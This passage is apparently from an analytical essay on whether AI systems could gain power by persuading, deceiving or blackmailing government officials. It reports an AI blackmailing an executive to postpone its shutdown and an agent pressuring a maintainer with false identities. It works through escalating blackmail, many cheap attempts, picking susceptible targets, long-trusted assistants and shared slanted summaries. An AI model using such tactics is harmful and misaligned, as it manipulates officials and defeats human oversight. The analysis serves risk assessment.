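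Approving a slightly generous budget might do the minister 10 units of harm, while giving an outsider control of a weapons system might do her 200, because she could go to prison for it. Blackmail should therefore work better for small requests than for large ones. The executive in Anthropic's simulation faced a small request, since postponing a shutdown would have done him little harm. A blackmailer can get around this limit by starting small. Once the minister has misused her office to protect a secret, she has a worse secret to protect, so exposure would harm her more and H goes up.

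A threat also reveals a hostile actor. A failed argument may go unnoticed, but a victim who reports blackmail can prompt an investigation that ends the attempt and perhaps the AI system's access to email. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, an AI agent used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused.

### Many attempts and chosen targets

An AI system would not have to persuade most officials to gain power through persuasion. It could contact a large number of people at little cost and might need only one of them to agree. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

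1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to persuade an official had a 1% chance of success, a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1% figure is hypothetical, and no experiment has measured the actual rate for a consequential request to an official.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. But if a method fails with 50 officials, the method itself may be bad, which makes it more likely to fail with the next one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method succeeds with one official in ten, and a 90% chance that it never works. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, and further attempts with the same method barely raise that chance.

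Officials can also warn each other. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the whole campaign and ending it, the chance of success before exposure is

0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

however many attempts the system has planned. A persuader who makes ordinary arguments for a policy may face no such risk, since lobbying is legal and familiar. One who asks for passwords or makes threats faces a much higher risk of being reported.

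The persuader can improve its odds by choosing whom to approach. Suppose that two of 100 officials each have a 40% chance of agreeing, and the others each have a 0.2% chance. The average is again about 1%. If the system can identify the two susceptible officials, approaching just those two gives it a 64% chance of persuading at least one (1 − 0.6²), and it alerts far fewer people.

There is good evidence that people differ in how easily they are persuaded. Some of the Brazilian officials changed their estimates a lot and others ignored the research, and a minority of believers in conspiracy theories abandoned them after one conversation. It is much less clear whether an AI system could identify the most easily persuaded officials in advance. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to recognize susceptible users, but those users were language models. In experiments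 with real people, giving models personal information about the participants seldom made the models much more persuasive.

A persuader also can't always choose whom to persuade. If only the defence minister can sign an order, the persuader has to convince that minister, however stubborn. The argument from many attempts is therefore stronger for goals that many people could help with, such as obtaining money or access to a computer, than for a decision that only one official can make.

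### Advisers with months of access

An AI assistant that an official uses every day has months to win the official's trust, whereas a stranger has only one conversation. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another that knows more about it and may have different aims. Legislators don't have time to study every proposal, so they already depend on staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks to select and summarize information. A language model could take over part of that work, which would give it the opportunity to omit information.

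Some ministers already use chatbots to develop their ideas. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives a chatbot his unsorted ideas, asks it for a structure and a few more ideas, and repeats this four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch made a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. If both statements are sincere, he and his ministry must be separating his thinking from his work as minister, which would be hard to do in practice.

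Repeated use might make an official less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An official could therefore be more likely to accept one piece of bad advice from an assistant that had given good advice for a year. The assistant would also have more information about the official than any stranger would, including private matters that it could use for deception or blackmail.

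But the experiments give only limited support to the idea that influence grows over time. A chatbot that secretly argued against its users' economic views for eight weeks had almost no effect, and the influence of risk scores on Virginia's judges shrank over time. Neither case closely resembles a minister asking an assistant for advice on the very decision the assistant is trying to influence. Testing that situation would require officials, or at least experienced professionals, to work with an assistant for months before it gave them one misleading recommendation.

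### Obstacles around a powerful person

People with authority usually have firmer views on their own area than study volunteers have on a policy they have just been assigned. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed listeners, and conspiracy believers were harder to persuade when the belief was important to them. Prior views therefore seem to reduce the effect without removing it.

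Personal stakes may be a greater obstacle. An official who hands over access to a secure system may lose their job, reputation and freedom. Effects on attitudes predicted behaviour poorly even for actions as easy as signing a petition.

High stakes can also make an official easier to persuade. If the AI system offers something the official badly wants, such as a way to win an election, self-interest becomes a reason to agree to its request. Experiments with a £1 bonus cannot show how people respond to such offers.

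In the contests between AI and experts, each listener heard from only one persuader per conversation. A minister normally hears from several people who disagree, some of whom are paid to find flaws in a proposal. In the conspiracy experiments, an immediate rebuttal undid the effect of a misleading chatbot, but a minister's staff can't correct a claim the minister never mentions to them.

Lack of time may protect officials too. AI seems to have beaten the experts mainly by sending a lot of information quickly, and an official who reads one page on each decision may never see most of it. The system must also reach the official. Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks on digital platforms may prevent this, but an assistant already on the official's computer does not face that problem.

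Verification works well against claims that somebody can check independently, such as an impersonator's claim to be the boss. It is less useful against an honest but one-sided case, or against a prediction about an untried policy.

### Several approvals and a shared adviser

Many important decisions need more than one person's agreement. A large payment may require two signatures, a law requires a majority, and a company's board can overrule its chief executive. If three people must all agree, and an attempt at persuasion has an independent 1% chance of working on each, it has a one-in-a-million chance of working on all three. The chance of at least one success in 100 such attempts, each on a new group of three, is about 0.01%, compared with about 63% for 100 attempts on people who can each decide alone.

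The protection is much weaker if the persuader can collect the approvals one at a time. If it can make 100 independent attempts on each of the three people, and anyone who agrees once stays persuaded, it has a 63% chance of persuading each of them and a 25% chance of persuading all three (0.63³). Requiring several approvals therefore works best when one person's refusal alerts the others, or when approvals expire.

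Independence also fails if the three people listen to the same adviser. Suppose they all rely on one chief of staff, whom the persuader wins over with a probability of 1%. If that happens, each of the three follows the chief of staff's recommendation with a probability of 70%, and otherwise none of them agrees. An attempt now succeeds with a probability of

0.01 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.34%

which is more than 3,000 times as high as before, even though each of the three is slightly less likely to agree than in the first example (0.7% instead of 1%). The table compares the three cases, all with invented numbers.

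| Who must agree | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 63% |
| Three people, independently | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Three people with a shared adviser | 0.34% | 29% |

An AI system could take the place of the chief of staff. If all three officials ask the same chatbot to summarize a proposal, a misleading summary can affect all of their decisions without anyone having to persuade them one by one. The 100 attempts would then be far from independent, because a model that gives a sound summary today will probably give a similar one tomorrow. The greater danger is a model with a consistent slant, which would mislead the officials every time the subject came up.

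Governments are already moving towards shared AI systems. According to AlgorithmWatch, the UK Ministry of Justice made a deal to give 2,500 civil servants a version of ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials may appear to agree only because they received similar answers to similar prompts. As summaries pass from junior officials to senior ones and then to ministers, everyone may assume somebody else has examined the trade-offs.

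In small tests, AlgorithmWatch also found that details in a prompt could change how a chatbot assessed the evidence. In one test, changing the named politician from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence supported most strongly. This did not happen in every test. Where it does, officials from the same party would tend to get answers with the same slant, while officials from rival parties would get differently slanted answers and might notice that something was wrong.

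This could happen even if the AI systems have no aims of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone uses the same few persuasive systems, the companies that supply them could gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier could influence many officials this way without contacting any of them.

Using several companies' chatbots would help only if their answers differ. AlgorithmWatch recounts that observers worked out the formula behind the US tariffs of April 2025 and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that it was far too simple. Nobody has proved that the administration took the formula from a chatbot, but if three officials had each consulted a different chatbot, they could all have come away with the same bad idea.
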